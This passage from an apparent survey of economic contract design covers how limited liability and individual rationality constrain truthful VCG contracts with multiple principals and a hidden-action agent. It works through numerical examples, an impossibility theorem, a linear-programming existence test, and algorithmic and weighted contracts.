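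The constraint costs the principal less when the agent has good alternatives. If the agent in the two-action example could gain 1 elsewhere, the principal would have to leave him 1 anyway, and the payments of 2 and 0 would cost her nothing extra. *Buying Opinions* contains a similar result for an agent who gathers information. With two states of the world and limited liability, the principal gets the information at the ideal cost if and only if she does not ask for too much of it, given the agent's cost of learning and what he could earn elsewhere.

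Limited liability costs the principal more when she faces other restrictions. In *Anonymous Contracts*, Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026) study a principal with many agents, each of whom works on his own task and is certain to fail without effort. If she can set a separate payment for each agent, limited liability costs her nothing, because an agent who makes no effort never earns anything. They ask what happens when she must treat the agents alike, so that pay depends only on how many succeed.

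Suppose each success is worth 1 to the principal. The first agent succeeds with probability ½ at a cost of 0.4, and the second succeeds with probability ¼ at a cost of 0.05.

- With separate payments, she pays 0.8 for the first agent's success and 0.2 for the second's. She keeps 0.30, which is all the welfare.
- With equal treatment and limited liability, her best contract pays about 1.07 to an agent who succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. She keeps about 0.22.
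- With equal treatment and negative payments, she can pay 1.4 to an agent who succeeds alone and charge each agent 1 if both succeed. She keeps 0.30 again.

The charge works because it takes more from the second agent, who needs less pay. The second agent often pays it because the first has also succeeded half the time when he succeeds, whereas the second has succeeded only a quarter of the time when the first succeeds. But the agents lose money when both succeed, which few people would accept.

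Brüstle and colleagues prove how large these gaps can become with *n* agents. Let *Q* be the highest success probability divided by the lowest. With limited liability, the welfare can exceed what the principal earns by a factor that grows with the smaller of *n* and the logarithm of *Q*, so the gap is largest when the agents differ widely. Paying one fixed amount for every success does almost as well as any other contract that treats the agents alike. Without limited liability, the factor never grows faster than the logarithm of *n*, and the gap is largest when the agents are identical. If no two agents have the same success probability, the principal can capture all the welfare.

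The constraint also makes contracts harder to compute. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design*, consider an agent whose cost per unit of effort is private. With limited liability, finding a single contract that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard. A menu of contracts, from which the agent picks one, can also earn the principal far more than any single contract. If payments may be negative and no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted combination of the other actions', a single contract is as good as any menu and can be computed quickly.

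With several agents who have private characteristics, the floor can leave the principal with almost nothing. In *Multi-Agent Contract Design Beyond Binary Actions*, Cacciamani, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) compare her earnings with the welfare in a version of the problem where effort costs more. In one case they construct, her best contract with non-random payments under the floor does not secure any fraction of that benchmark, however much they raise the costs. Paying a share of the outcome minus a fixed charge restores the guarantee she would have if the agents had no private characteristics. Even with negative payments, the gap between her earnings and the actual welfare can be arbitrarily large.

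## Testing whether negative payments can be avoided

If everyone knows what a project is worth to a principal, she can always get the best action without negative payments by paying more. A VCG contract must also give her reason to report her values truthfully and leave her willing to sign, and both requirements limit what a designer can add to the payments. In the two-action example, the auction-inspired contract pays the agent 1 on success and −2 on failure, and three obvious ways of removing the −2 all fail.

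### Three quick repairs

The simplest fix is to pay zero on failure instead of −2. With payments of 1 and 0, the agent idles, as the discussion of debt contracts showed, and welfare falls from 2 to 1.5.

A designer could instead add 2 to both payments, making them 3 on success and 0 on failure, and the agent would work. But the 2 is the principal's contribution, which the designer calculated from the principal's own report. Adding it back gives a first-price contract, in which she pays the value she reported. She keeps nothing if she reports honestly, but she gains 1.5 on average if she reports that success is worth nothing to her, because she then pays nothing and the project still succeeds half the time with the agent idle.

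Adding back a smaller amount does not solve the problem. The agent will work for 2 on success and 0 on failure, so suppose the principal pays those amounts when her report makes work the best action and pays nothing otherwise. If success is really worth 3 to her, she keeps 1 by reporting honestly and 1.5 by reporting zero. Work is the best action whenever success is worth more than 2 to her, but she does better by reporting zero when it is worth between 2 and 4.

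The remaining repair is to add a fixed amount that the principal pays whatever she reports. The designer can add 1 to the narrower payments, which are 1 and −1 when work is best and zero when idling is best. The principal then pays 2 on success and 0 on failure if her report calls for work, and 1 in either outcome if it calls for idling. With a real value of 3, she keeps 1 if she reports honestly and 0.5 if she reports zero, so she has no reason to report zero. The agent works when he should and never owes anything. But a principal who values success at less than 2 and failure at zero loses on average, and one who values both at zero pays 1 and gets nothing of value.

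A different repair might avoid all of these faults. To rule that out, a designer needs a description of every truthful contract that leads the agent to the best action.

### The whole family

In every VCG contract, a principal's average payment has the form

*expected payment = constant term − the others' welfare under the chosen action.*

The others' welfare is the value that the other principals report for the action, minus the agent's cost. With one principal, there are no other reports, so the constant term is a single number and the others' welfare is −1 if the agent works and 0 if he idles. The principal therefore pays the constant term plus 1 for work and the constant term alone for idling. The constant term is 0 in the auction-inspired contract and 1 in the contract with the fixed addition.

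Suppose two principals each value success at 3. When the agent works, the welfare of everyone other than a given principal is 3 − 1 = 2. The auction-inspired contract sets each principal's constant term to 2, so each pays nothing on average. To collect 1 from the first principal, the designer would have to raise her constant term to 3. That term can depend on the second principal's report but not on the first's.

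The uniqueness theorem of Alon and colleagues shows that no other contracts are available when the possible values form a convex set. It builds on Holmström's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979), which concerns public decisions such as whether to build a bridge. Green and Laffont had already proved that VCG payments are the only ones that always make honesty the best choice when people may have any valuation. Holmström proved that the same holds for a smaller set of valuations if every valuation in the set can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the set. He regarded this as bad news, because VCG payments generally do not add up to zero, and restricting the possible valuations does not usually make better schemes possible.

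The proof starts with any truthful contract under which the agent always takes the action with the highest reported welfare. For each principal, it defines the constant term as her expected payment plus the others' welfare. It must then show that this sum does not depend on her own report.

When the other principals' reports are fixed, a principal's average gain is the welfare of the chosen action, calculated with her real valuation, minus the constant term. If her real valuation is *u*, she must not do better by reporting another possible valuation, *v*. So the constant term after a report of *u* can exceed the constant term after a report of *v* by at most the welfare lost when the agent acts on the false report. The same holds with *u* and *v* exchanged.

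If both reports lead to the same action, a false report loses no welfare, so the two constant terms are equal. If they lead to different actions, one can move from *u* to *v* along a straight line, which stays inside the set because the set is convex. Each action's welfare changes at a constant rate along the line, so with a finite number of actions the best one changes only a finite number of times. At each change, the old and new actions have equal welfare, so a false report just before or after it loses almost no welfare, and the constant term cannot jump. The term is therefore the same at *u* and *v*. Holmström's lemma, which Alon and colleagues use for this step, also covers decisions that vary continuously.

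In the two-action example, the best action changes from idling to working when the value of success passes 2. Suppose the designer sets the constant term to 0 below that value and to 1 above it. A principal whose value is 2.1 pays 2 and keeps 0.1 if she reports honestly. If she reports 1.9, the agent idles and she keeps 1.05. At her true value, welfare is 1.1 if the agent works and 1.05 if the agent idles, so she would report honestly only if the constant term rose by 0.05 or less.

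### Payments for each outcome

The family formula gives only averages, and a contract needs a payment for every outcome. Alon and colleagues also characterised these payments. In a simplified form, each principal's payment is

*payment for an outcome = expected payment + incentive payment for that outcome − average incentive payment.*

Each principal's incentive payments are a list of non-negative numbers. The only condition on them is that their sum over the principals would lead the agent to the best action. When he takes that action, the last two terms of the formula cancel out on average, so they change how his pay varies with the outcome but not how much a principal expects to pay. A principal's incentive payments can therefore depend on her own report without giving her a reason to lie.

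The formula produces three of the contracts for a principal who values success at 3:

| Constant term | Incentive payments (success, failure) | Expected payment for work | Payment on success | Payment on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 2, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first row is the auction-inspired contract, which uses the principal's reported values as incentive payments. The second row has the narrowest gap that still makes the agent work, so only a higher constant term can raise the failure payment to zero.

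### The impossibility theorem

Alon and colleagues proved that in some settings no VCG contract satisfies both individual rationality and limited liability. The full proof, in the appendix of their preprint, is by contradiction and uses the two-action example.

1. When the principal values success at 3 and failure at 0, work is the best action. The agent works only if the success payment is at least 2 higher than the failure payment. Limited liability requires a failure payment of at least 0, so the success payment is at least 2.
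2. Work always succeeds, so the principal pays at least 2 on average. Her expected payment for work is the constant term plus 1, so the constant term is at least 1.
3. When the principal values both outcomes at 0, idling is the best action, and she pays the constant term on average. She gets nothing of value, so individual rationality requires a constant term of at most 0.

The constant term does not depend on her report, so it must be the same number in steps 2 and 3, which is impossible. By the uniqueness theorem, no contract outside the VCG family is both truthful and sure to get the best action, so leaving the family would not help.

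The conflict requires both a hidden action and private values. If the principal could see what the agent did, she could pay 1 for work and nothing for idling, with a constant term of 0. If everyone knew that she valued success at 3, step 3 would not arise, and any constant term from 1 to 2 would work. Alon and colleagues point out that a contract with all the properties always exists when the values are public, because each principal can pay her value for the outcome, though this leaves her with no gain. In the example, she would pay 3 on success and 0 on failure, with a constant term of 2.

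### A similar result about trade

Economists have long known of a similar conflict in trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller with an object and a buyer who may want it. Each of them privately knows what it is worth to them, and the two values are independent and can lie anywhere in intervals that overlap. They proved that no bargaining procedure can do all of the following:

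- give both parties a reason to be honest;
- ensure that neither expects to lose;
- transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more;
- work without outside money.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider must contribute at least 1/6 on average. Under VCG, when the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. Each gains 0.5, the entire gain from the trade, and the outsider supplies the missing 0.5. The average shortfall over all pairs of values, counting those with no trade as zero, is 1/6, which equals the minimum.

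Alon and colleagues compare the principals to the traders and the agent to the person who runs the procedure. They note that the trade result needs two people with private values, whereas theirs holds with a single principal. In trade, the shortfall arises because both parties must receive the same surplus, so the procedure pays it out twice. With one principal, the shortfall is the agent's rent, which comes from the hidden action.

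Both causes are present when two principals each value success at 3. The overlap between their contributions lowers the total they pay on average from 1 to 0, and the rent raises the pay the agent needs from 1 to 2.

The trade theorem uses a weaker standard of honesty, requiring only that honesty be the best choice on average when the other party is also honest. It therefore rules out more procedures than a theorem about truthful contracts would. With a single principal, no one else's reports matter, so the two standards are the same.

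### The payment ceiling

The proof for the two-action example compares the least the agent must receive with the most the principal can pay. A designer can make the same comparison in any setting, using the minimum payment from the previous section and the sum of the principals' payment ceilings.

A truthful principal's average gain is the best welfare, counted with her values, minus the constant term. Individual rationality requires this gain to be at least zero for every set of values that she could have, and the constant term is the same for all of them. It therefore cannot exceed the best welfare in the least favorable case, when her values are the ones that make the best welfare lowest. This gives

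*payment ceiling = best welfare with her least favorable values − the others' welfare under the chosen action.*

If a principal might value nothing, her least favorable case is the same as her absence, so the most she can be charged is the loss her presence causes the others. The auction-inspired contract already charges that amount. So when every principal might value nothing, no other VCG contract that satisfies individual rationality pays the agent more on average.

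The ceiling is higher if the designer knows more. Suppose he knows that success is worth at least 2 to the only principal in the two-action example. In the least favorable case, her values are 2 and 0, so the best welfare is 1 and her ceiling for work is 1 + 1 = 2, which equals the minimum payment. If he knows only that success is worth at least 1, the best welfare in the least favorable case is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1.5, which is below the minimum payment.

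The rule predates its use in contracts. In *Efficient Mechanism Design*, Krishna and Perry (1998) proved that an auctioneer who insists on the efficient allocation earns the most by basing each bidder's payment on a comparison with the outcome if she had her least favorable values, rather than the outcome if she were absent.

A linear programme finds the ceiling. Let *q*(*k*, *j*) again be the probability of outcome *j* under action *k*, let *c*(*k*) be the action's cost, and let *B*(*j*) be the total value that the other principals report for outcome *j*. The programme chooses values *v*(*j*) that the principal could have, and a number *H*, to

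*minimise H*

subject to

*Σⱼ q(k, j) (B(j) + v(j)) − c(k) ≤ H for every action k.*

The constraints require *H* to be at least the welfare of every action, so the smallest possible *H* is the best welfare in the least favorable case. Subtracting the others' welfare under the chosen action from this value gives the ceiling.

### The test

Alon and colleagues proved that a truthful, welfare-maximising contract with both individual rationality and limited liability exists exactly when, for all reports that the principals could make,

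*minimum payment for the best action ≤ sum of the payment ceilings.*

The condition is necessary. Under limited liability, the payments are non-negative and lead the agent to the best action, so their average total is at least the minimum payment. Under individual rationality, no principal pays more than her ceiling, so the ceilings must add up to at least that minimum. The condition is also sufficient, because the designer can raise every constant term to its highest level and divide the cheapest incentive payments among the principals.

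Similar tests exist for budget balance, meaning that participants' payments cover everything without outside money. Krishna and Perry proved that an efficient mechanism can balance its budget if and only if the efficient mechanism with the highest charges has a surplus on average. Kosenok and Severinov (2004), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, credit Makowski and Mezzetti (1994) with a closely related condition, that the expected deficit must not exceed the total fees participants would pay to take part. These tests average over all the values people might have, so a surplus for some values can offset a deficit for others. Limited liability applies to each report separately, so the contract test allows no such offsetting.

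The principals could make infinitely many reports, but the designer needs only one comparison per action, because the minimum payment depends on the reports only through the action they make best. For each action, the designer finds the lowest sum of ceilings among the reports that make it best and compares that sum with the minimum payment. If the sum is at least as large as the payment, the same is true for all other reports that make that action best.

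Solving one larger linear programme for each action gives the lowest sum. Each programme optimizes over the principals' reports and their least favorable values together, with the reports restricted to those that make the action best. This restriction is also linear, because reported welfare is a weighted sum of the reported values minus a fixed cost. With two principals and two outcomes, each programme has ten variables: four reported values, four least favorable values and one *H* for each principal. With a hundred principals and five outcomes, it has 1,100 variables, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

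Algorithm 2 in the paper by Alon and colleagues carries out this test. For each action, it solves the programme and compares the result with the minimum payment. If any action fails, the algorithm returns "Impossible". The designer needs to know the costs, the probabilities and the sets of possible values, but can run the test before any principal reports anything.

#### The two-action example

Suppose a single principal could have any non-negative values. Idling passes the test because its minimum payment and its ceiling are both 0. For work, the least favorable values are 0 and 0, which give a best welfare of 0. The others' welfare is −1, so the ceiling is 0 − (−1) = 1 whatever the principal reports. The minimum payment for work is 2, which exceeds this ceiling, so work fails the test.

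With two principals, the ceilings depend on the reports. The table shows some of the reports that make work the best action, with failure worth 0 to both principals.

| Reported values of success | First principal's ceiling | Second principal's ceiling | Sum | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
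| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The lowest possible sum is 0, so the programme for work compares 2 with 0, and the test fails by a wider margin than with one principal. The sum falls as the principals value success more, because each of them then has less effect on the decision.

Reports from principals who disagree can pass. Suppose the first principal values success at 6 and the second values only failure, at 2, perhaps because she sells a rival product. Welfare is 5 if the agent works and 4 if he idles. Without the first principal, the best welfare would be 1. When she is included, the others' welfare is −1, so her ceiling is the difference, 2. The second principal's ceiling is 0, so the ceilings sum to 2, which is just enough to pass. The setting as a whole still fails because other reports do, but the designer can calculate which reports would lead to a negative payment.

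### Values with gaps

The test assumes that the set of possible values is convex. If the set has gaps, a setting that fails the test may still have a suitable contract.

Suppose that success in the two-action example can be worth only 0 or 5 to the principal. If she reports 0, she could pay nothing. If she reports 5, she could pay 2 on success and nothing on failure. When the real value is 5, she keeps 3 by reporting it honestly and 2.5 by reporting 0. When the real value is 0, she would lose 2 by reporting 5. The contract has every property, even though her ceiling of 1 is below the minimum payment of 2. In effect, the constant term jumps from 0 to 1, and no principal has a value close enough to the jump to gain by lying.

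*Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives an auction with the same feature. A bidder wants exactly one of two items, A or B. The auctioneer knows that the item she wants is worth at least 4 to her, but doesn't know which item it is. Rivals bid 1 for A and 3 for B. If she bids 5 for A, the usual VCG payment is 1 and the ceiling formula gives 2. But the auctioneer could charge her 4 for whichever item she wins, and she would still have no reason to lie.

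The general solution allows a separate constant term for each connected part of the set of possible values. It limits how far these terms can differ, so that nobody gains by reporting values from another part. A linear programme then finds the highest terms that meet these limits.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem has the same exception. Suppose that the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both agree, both have reason to be honest, the outcome is efficient, and neither loses. The theorem applies again if every value from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer has even a small positive probability density.

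If the test passes on a convex set of values, it also passes when some of those values cannot occur, because a contract that keeps principals honest across the whole set also keeps them honest across the values that remain.

### Reading the result

If the test fails, the agent might still at least break even, so the designer also compares the sum of the ceilings with the agent's cost.

| Setting | Lowest sum of ceilings | Agent's cost | Minimum payment |
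|---|---|---|---|
| Two principals who want different jobs, each certain to succeed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One principal, three-action example, full effort | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| One principal, two-action example, work | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two principals, two-action example, work | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When the ceilings cover the minimum payment, the designer can avoid negative payments without giving anything up. In the setting with two jobs, the result shows which job the agent did, so he earns no rent and the minimum payment equals his cost. The principal whose job he does causes that cost, so she can always pay at least that much.

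Alon and colleagues tested their two examples in which first-price contracts lose welfare. The one with ten principals and three jobs passes for the same reason as the setting with two jobs. The other, with a single principal, passes because the designer knows that she values every outcome highly. In a version with two actions, she values each outcome at 2 or more. Work costs 0.95 and always produces the better outcome, while idling produces it 40% of the time. The minimum payment that induces work is about 1.58, below her ceiling of 2 + 0.95 = 2.95.

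**The ceilings cover the cost but not the minimum payment.** With a single principal, the ceiling is never below the cost, because the best welfare is never negative. If the principal might value nothing, the ceiling equals the cost. The test then passes only if every action that could be best leaves the agent no rent.

The agent must be able to lose an amount equal to the shortfall between the ceilings and the minimum payment. Subtracting this shortfall from every payment in the cheapest contract without negative payments lowers the agent's average pay to the sum of the ceilings. The shortfall is 1 in the two-action example and 0.5 in the three-action example, equal to the savings the agent needed in each to sign a contract that leaves him no rent. An outsider who added the shortfall to every payment would also solve the problem, like the outsider in Myerson and Satterthwaite's trade.

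If the ceilings do not cover the cost, which can happen only with two or more principals, the agent loses money on average. A deposit cannot help, as the earlier two-principal examples showed. The designer has to find outside money or give up truthfulness, individual rationality or the best action.

This can happen even when the surplus is large. If a hundred shop owners each value success at 3, work costs the agent 1 and creates a surplus of 299, but no single owner affects the decision, so every ceiling is 0. In the two-action example, if all the principals prefer success and each one's possible valuations include zero, their ceilings never add up to more than 1, however many principals there are.

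The same difficulty arises with public goods. Krishna and Perry used their budget test to prove that a group cannot in general both decide efficiently whether to carry out a public project and pay for it. Kosenok and Severinov cite a stronger result by Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), who showed that under any feasible mechanism, the probability of providing a public good goes to zero as the group grows.

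The result can reverse depending on what the designer knows about the owners' lowest possible values. Suppose he knows that success is worth at least 0.02 to each of the hundred owners. Each ceiling for work is then at least 0.02, because even an owner with the lowest possible value would raise the welfare of work by that amount. The ceilings add up to at least 2, which covers the minimum payment.

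## Charging the principals more

When the principals' ceilings cover the minimum payment, a designer can charge the principals for the shortfall and still get honest reports and the best action. Only the constant terms rise, so the principals keep less and the agent keeps more. Alon and colleagues give two such contracts. The first bases each principal's charge on what the designer knows about her possible values, and the second bases it on an estimate of her values from the other principals' reports.

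### The algorithmic contract

A short program, Algorithm 1 in their paper, produces the payments of the algorithmic contract. Once the principals have reported, it goes through these steps:

1. For each principal, find the best welfare in her least favorable case, given the others' reports. This is her constant term.
2. Subtract the others' welfare under the best action to get her ceiling.
3. Find the cheapest non-negative payments that lead the agent to the best action. Their average is the minimum payment.
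4. If the minimum payment exceeds the sum of the ceilings, return "Impossible".
5. Give each principal a share of the cheapest payments. The shares add up to 1, and nobody's share of the minimum payment may exceed her ceiling.
6. Compute what each principal pays for each outcome.

The formula in the last step simplifies to

*payment = (ceiling − share × minimum payment) + share × cheapest payment for the outcome.*

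The part in brackets is a fixed fee that the principal pays in every outcome. Step 5 keeps it from being negative, and the second part cannot be negative either, so the contract satisfies limited liability. The fixed fees do not affect the agent's choice, and the remaining parts add up to the cheapest payments, so he takes the best action.

On average, each principal pays her ceiling, so this is a VCG contract that satisfies individual rationality. Several sets of shares may satisfy step 5, but the choice among them does not change anyone's average payment.

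Alon and colleagues proved that if a setting has any truthful, welfare-maximising contract that satisfies both individual rationality and limited liability, the algorithmic contract is one such contract. Steps 1, 3 and 5 are linear programmes, so the contract can be computed quickly.

### A known floor on values

In the two-action example, the existence test fails when the principal could have any non-negative values. If everyone instead knows that she values every outcome at 1 or more, her least favorable values are 1 for both success and failure. Idling is then the best action, with a welfare of 1, so the constant term is 1.

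If her report makes work the best action, her ceiling is 1 − (−1) = 2. The minimum payment is also 2, so her fixed fee is zero and she pays 2 on success and 0 on failure. If her report makes idling the best action, her ceiling is 1 and the agent needs no incentive, so she pays 1 whatever the outcome.

| Real value of success and failure | Best action | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Her average gain | Agent's average gain |
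|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | Work | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | Idle | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Idle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first principal would keep 1.5 if her report called for idling, so she prefers to report honestly. The second would keep nothing if her report called for work. In general, a principal gains more from the work payments than from the flat payment of 1 exactly when work has the higher welfare. No principal loses on average, and the agent never pays.

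The payment of 1 for doing nothing is odd, because the agent would do that for free. Without this payment, the first principal could report low values, pay nothing and keep 2.5.

This is the earlier repair that added a fixed 1 to the payments. It now works because the designer knows that no principal would lose money by signing.

*Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information* (Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm, 2023) describes charges of this type as first-price payments with a discount. In the auction-inspired contract, the discount is the principal's contribution to welfare. With a floor, it is only the welfare she adds above her least favorable case. The principal who values success at 4 gets a discount of 3 in the auction-inspired contract and pays 1 for work. With the floor, she gets a discount of 2 and pays 2. The discount is what she earns from her private information,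 and it shrinks as the designer learns more.

A floor of 1 is enough for any number of principals, because each one's ceiling is at least 1 and two of them cover the minimum payment. Suppose the first principal values success at 4 and failure at 1, and the second values both at 1. Work is the best action, and the ceilings are 2 and 1. If they take equal shares, the first pays 2 on success and 1 on failure, and the second pays 1 on success and nothing on failure. The second principal pays 1 even though she does not care what the agent does and gains nothing from the contract.

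A floor can also make the principal better off than she would be under a first-price contract. In the two-action version of Alon and colleagues' example, she values each outcome at 2 or more, and working costs the agent 0.95. Suppose the better outcome is worth 4.5 to her and the worse one 2. Under a first-price contract she reports 2 for both, the agent idles, and she keeps 1. Under the VCG contract with a constant term of 2, she pays 2.95 for the better outcome and about 1.37 for the worse one, the agent works, and she keeps 1.55. The agent gains 2 under either contract, so the whole improvement goes to her.

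### When the floor is wrong

The remedy requires the designer to know the floor before anyone reports. He cannot ask a principal for her own floor, because she would say zero.

A designer's mistake about the floor can be harmless. Suppose the designer believes in the floor of 1, but the principal values success at 3 and failure at 0. She can report 4 and 1, for which work is still the best action, and she keeps 3 − 2 = 1. A principal is willing to sign if the best welfare with her real values is at least as high as the constant term, and hers is 2. A principal who values success at 1.5 and failure at 0 has a best welfare of 0.75, so she refuses because she would lose 0.25 by signing.

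Balcan and colleagues found the same pattern in a more general model, where a prediction that is wrong about a participant's values can still raise revenue. They also loosened the predictions by a random amount, so that revenue falls gradually as the predictions get worse. That safety margin is not available in the two-action example because, with a single principal, any constant term below 1 makes the payment on failure negative again.

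The designer may also infer a floor from the other principals' reports. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a landowner who auctions mineral rights without knowing what is in the ground. He expects the bids to cluster around a high or a low value, so he can use some of them to set a minimum for the rest. Prasad and colleagues showed that the VCG formula remains the only truthful and efficient one in such cases, as long as each participant's possible values form a connected set once the others' values are known.

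Suppose two owners have shops in the same town. If the town is busy, each values any outcome at 1 or more, and if it is quiet, each values any outcome at 0.4 or less. The designer does not know whether the town is busy, but can add 1 to an owner's constant term whenever the other owner's report indicates that it is. In a quiet town, success is worth at most 0.8 to the two of them, so it is best for the agent to idle and nobody needs to pay. But an owner in a quiet town loses money if the other falsely reports a busy one, so individual rationality depends on the others being honest. This is a weaker guarantee than Alon and colleagues require.

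### Charging no more than necessary

The algorithmic contract charges every principal her ceiling, even when the agent needs much less. If ten principals each value any outcome at 1 or more, the agent receives at least 10 on average for work that costs him 1 and requires a payment of at least 2.

The excess is largest when the values are public. A principal then has only one possible set of values, so her ceiling is the full value of the best action to her. In the two-action example with a publicly known value of 3 for success, Algorithm 1 sets payments of 3 on success and 1 on failure. The agent always succeeds if he works, so the principal keeps nothing. Alon and colleagues remark that their algorithmic approach charges the principals only the minimum payment when values are public, but this does not follow from the constant terms in Algorithm 1.

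Lowering the constant terms easily gives that result. With one principal, a constant term of 1 gives payments of 2 and 0, and she keeps 1. With several, the designer can divide the cheapest payments in proportion to what the best action is worth to each. The principals can always afford this, because the cheapest payments never cost more than paying their full values would. Two principals known to value success at 3 each would each pay 1 on success and nothing on failure, and keep 2.

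With private values, the designer has less freedom because one set of constant terms has to work for every report. He can still start from the auction-inspired constant terms and add only a fraction of the increase that the floors allow. The fraction has to be the same for all reports, and it is large enough if the average payments cover the minimum payment for each report. With ten principals and a floor of 1, a fifth of the increase is enough, so each principal pays 0.2 more than in the auction-inspired contract instead of 1 more.

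### One floor for the total or one for each principal

Alon and colleagues' proof shows that if a setting fails the test, requiring only the total payment to the agent to be non-negative does not fix the problem.

The minimum payment is already a limit on the total, and the ceilings do not depend on limited liability. So any setting that has a suitable contract with a floor on the total passes the existing test. The algorithmic contract then works in that setting with no negative individual payments, even if the original contract paid one of the principals on average.

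The result depends on a designer who sets all the payments together. Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022), in *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, study two financiers who each write their own contract with the same manager. Each knows only some of the actions he could take and judges a contract by its worst case. There, the kind of floor matters:

- With a floor on the total, each financier can claim part of what the other pays the manager. He ends up with a smaller share of the output than if the financiers had colluded, and the total surplus is lower.
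- With a floor on each contract, each financier pays the manager a fee in return for a share of the output. His own share is higher than under collusion, and so is the surplus.
- With no floor, the financiers sell him the output for a fixed price, and the outcome is efficient.

### Estimating values from the other principals' reports

The weighted contract charges each principal according to an estimate of what she wants, based on the other principals' reports. It does not use a floor on her values.

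The estimates come from a correlation graph, which links the principals by weights between 0 and 1. Each principal's report is divided among the estimates for the others, with none going into her own, and the weights on her report add up to 1. Alon and colleagues suggest interpreting the weights as the similarity of the principals' economic circumstances, so people in the same city might be linked to each other but not to people elsewhere.

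Before combining the reports, the designer subtracts from each one the value of that principal's worst outcome. Every report then has a lowest value of zero and shows only how much she prefers the other outcomes. The payment is

*payment = best welfare with her estimate − welfare of the chosen action with her estimate + her estimated value for the outcome,*

where both welfare figures use the estimate in place of her own report.

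The first figure is never below the second, and no estimated value is negative, so limited liability always holds. A principal's own report affects her payment only through the chosen action, so the contract is truthful. The estimates add up to the sum of the adjusted reports, and this sum leads the agent to the same action as the reports themselves.

Only individual rationality is in doubt. A principal's average gain is the best welfare with her real values minus the best welfare with her estimate. The contract is therefore individually rational exactly when, for every possible set of values, replacing any one principal's values with her estimate does not raise the best welfare.

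Alon and colleagues illustrate this with three principals who value each outcome at between 10 and 15. The agent can choose an action that costs nothing and always produces outcome 1, or one that costs 1 and produces outcome 2 with probability 3/4.

| Principal | Value of outcome 1 | Value of outcome 2 | After subtracting the lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 13 | 0 and 2 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 0 and 2 |
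| Third | 10 | 11 | 0 and 1 |

The first action has a welfare of 33 and the second 35.75, so the second is best. In the graph, the first principal's estimate weights the second principal's report by 0.8 and the third's by 0.5. The estimate is therefore 0 for outcome 1 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1 for outcome 2. With this estimate in place of her own values, the first action has a welfare of 22 and the second 24.825. Since 24.825 is below 35.75, the condition holds for her.

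The second action is best with or without the estimate, so the first two terms of her payment cancel. She pays nothing for outcome 1 and 2.1 for outcome 2, an average of 1.575 for something worth 12.5 to her. The contract is individually rational throughout the setting because a principal's estimate for any outcome is at most 10 and her real value is at least 10.

The table compares the contracts on the same example. In the last row, the designer adds ⅓ to each principal's auction-inspired constant term, which is enough to satisfy limited liability for any reports in this setting.

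| Contract | Total pay for outcome 1 | Total pay for outcome 2 | Average pay | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-inspired | −3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted | 0 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Algorithmic | 29 | 30⅓ | 30 | 29 |
| Algorithmic, with lower constant terms | 0 | 1⅓ | 1 | 0 |

The weighted contract costs the principals much less here than the original algorithmic contract, and it needs only one formula instead of several linear programmes. But it works in fewer settings. Alon and colleagues give two conditions under which a suitable graph exists. One is that all principals have the same average value for each action, in which case first-price contracts already lead to the best action. The other is that every value lies between a known minimum and twice that minimum, so the designer still needs to know a floor on the values.

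When the principals differ more than the graph allows, the weighted contract overcharges some of them. With two principals, each one's estimate has to be the other's adjusted report. Suppose that in the two-action example the first principal values success at 3 and the second values it at 0. Work is the best action, and the second principal has to pay 3 for success. With a single principal, the contract cannot be written because there is no other report to estimate from.

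Payments in the weighted contract stay in proportion to the reported values, unlike those in Crémer and McLean's auction, which also depend on other people's reports. But a principal with unusual tastes would refuse to sign the contract.

In *BROCADE*, Shi, Lavi and Zhang (2026) study a model where several principals share a team of agents. Their contract randomly divides the principals into two groups. It uses one group's reports to calculate how much the best single price would raise from that group, then uses that figure to set the other group's total charge. A principal's report therefore cannot change the total her own group is asked to pay. The contract does not need a floor on values or a correlation graph, but it can exclude principals from the project's benefits and guarantees only part of the project's potential value.

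## Accepting less than full efficiency

When a setting fails the existence test, a truthful contract that always gets the agent to take the best action must either include a negative payment or make some principal lose by signing. A designer who rules out both can let the agent take a worse action for some reports, or keep the best action and find someone outside the contract to pay part of the cost.

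### First-price contracts

In a first-price contract, each principal pays the value she reported. Payments are never negative because nobody can report a negative value, but principals have a reason to understate their values. The resulting welfare depends on the equilibrium, a set of reports from which no principal can gain by changing hers alone. Alon and colleagues compare the best possible welfare with the welfare in the worst equilibrium (the "price of anarchy") and in the best one (the "price of stability").

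In the three-job example of a bad equilibrium, the agent does job C because the principals who want job A offer nothing. With *n* principals, welfare is then 1/(*n* − 2) of the maximum, which is 1/8 for ten principals and 1/98 for a hundred.

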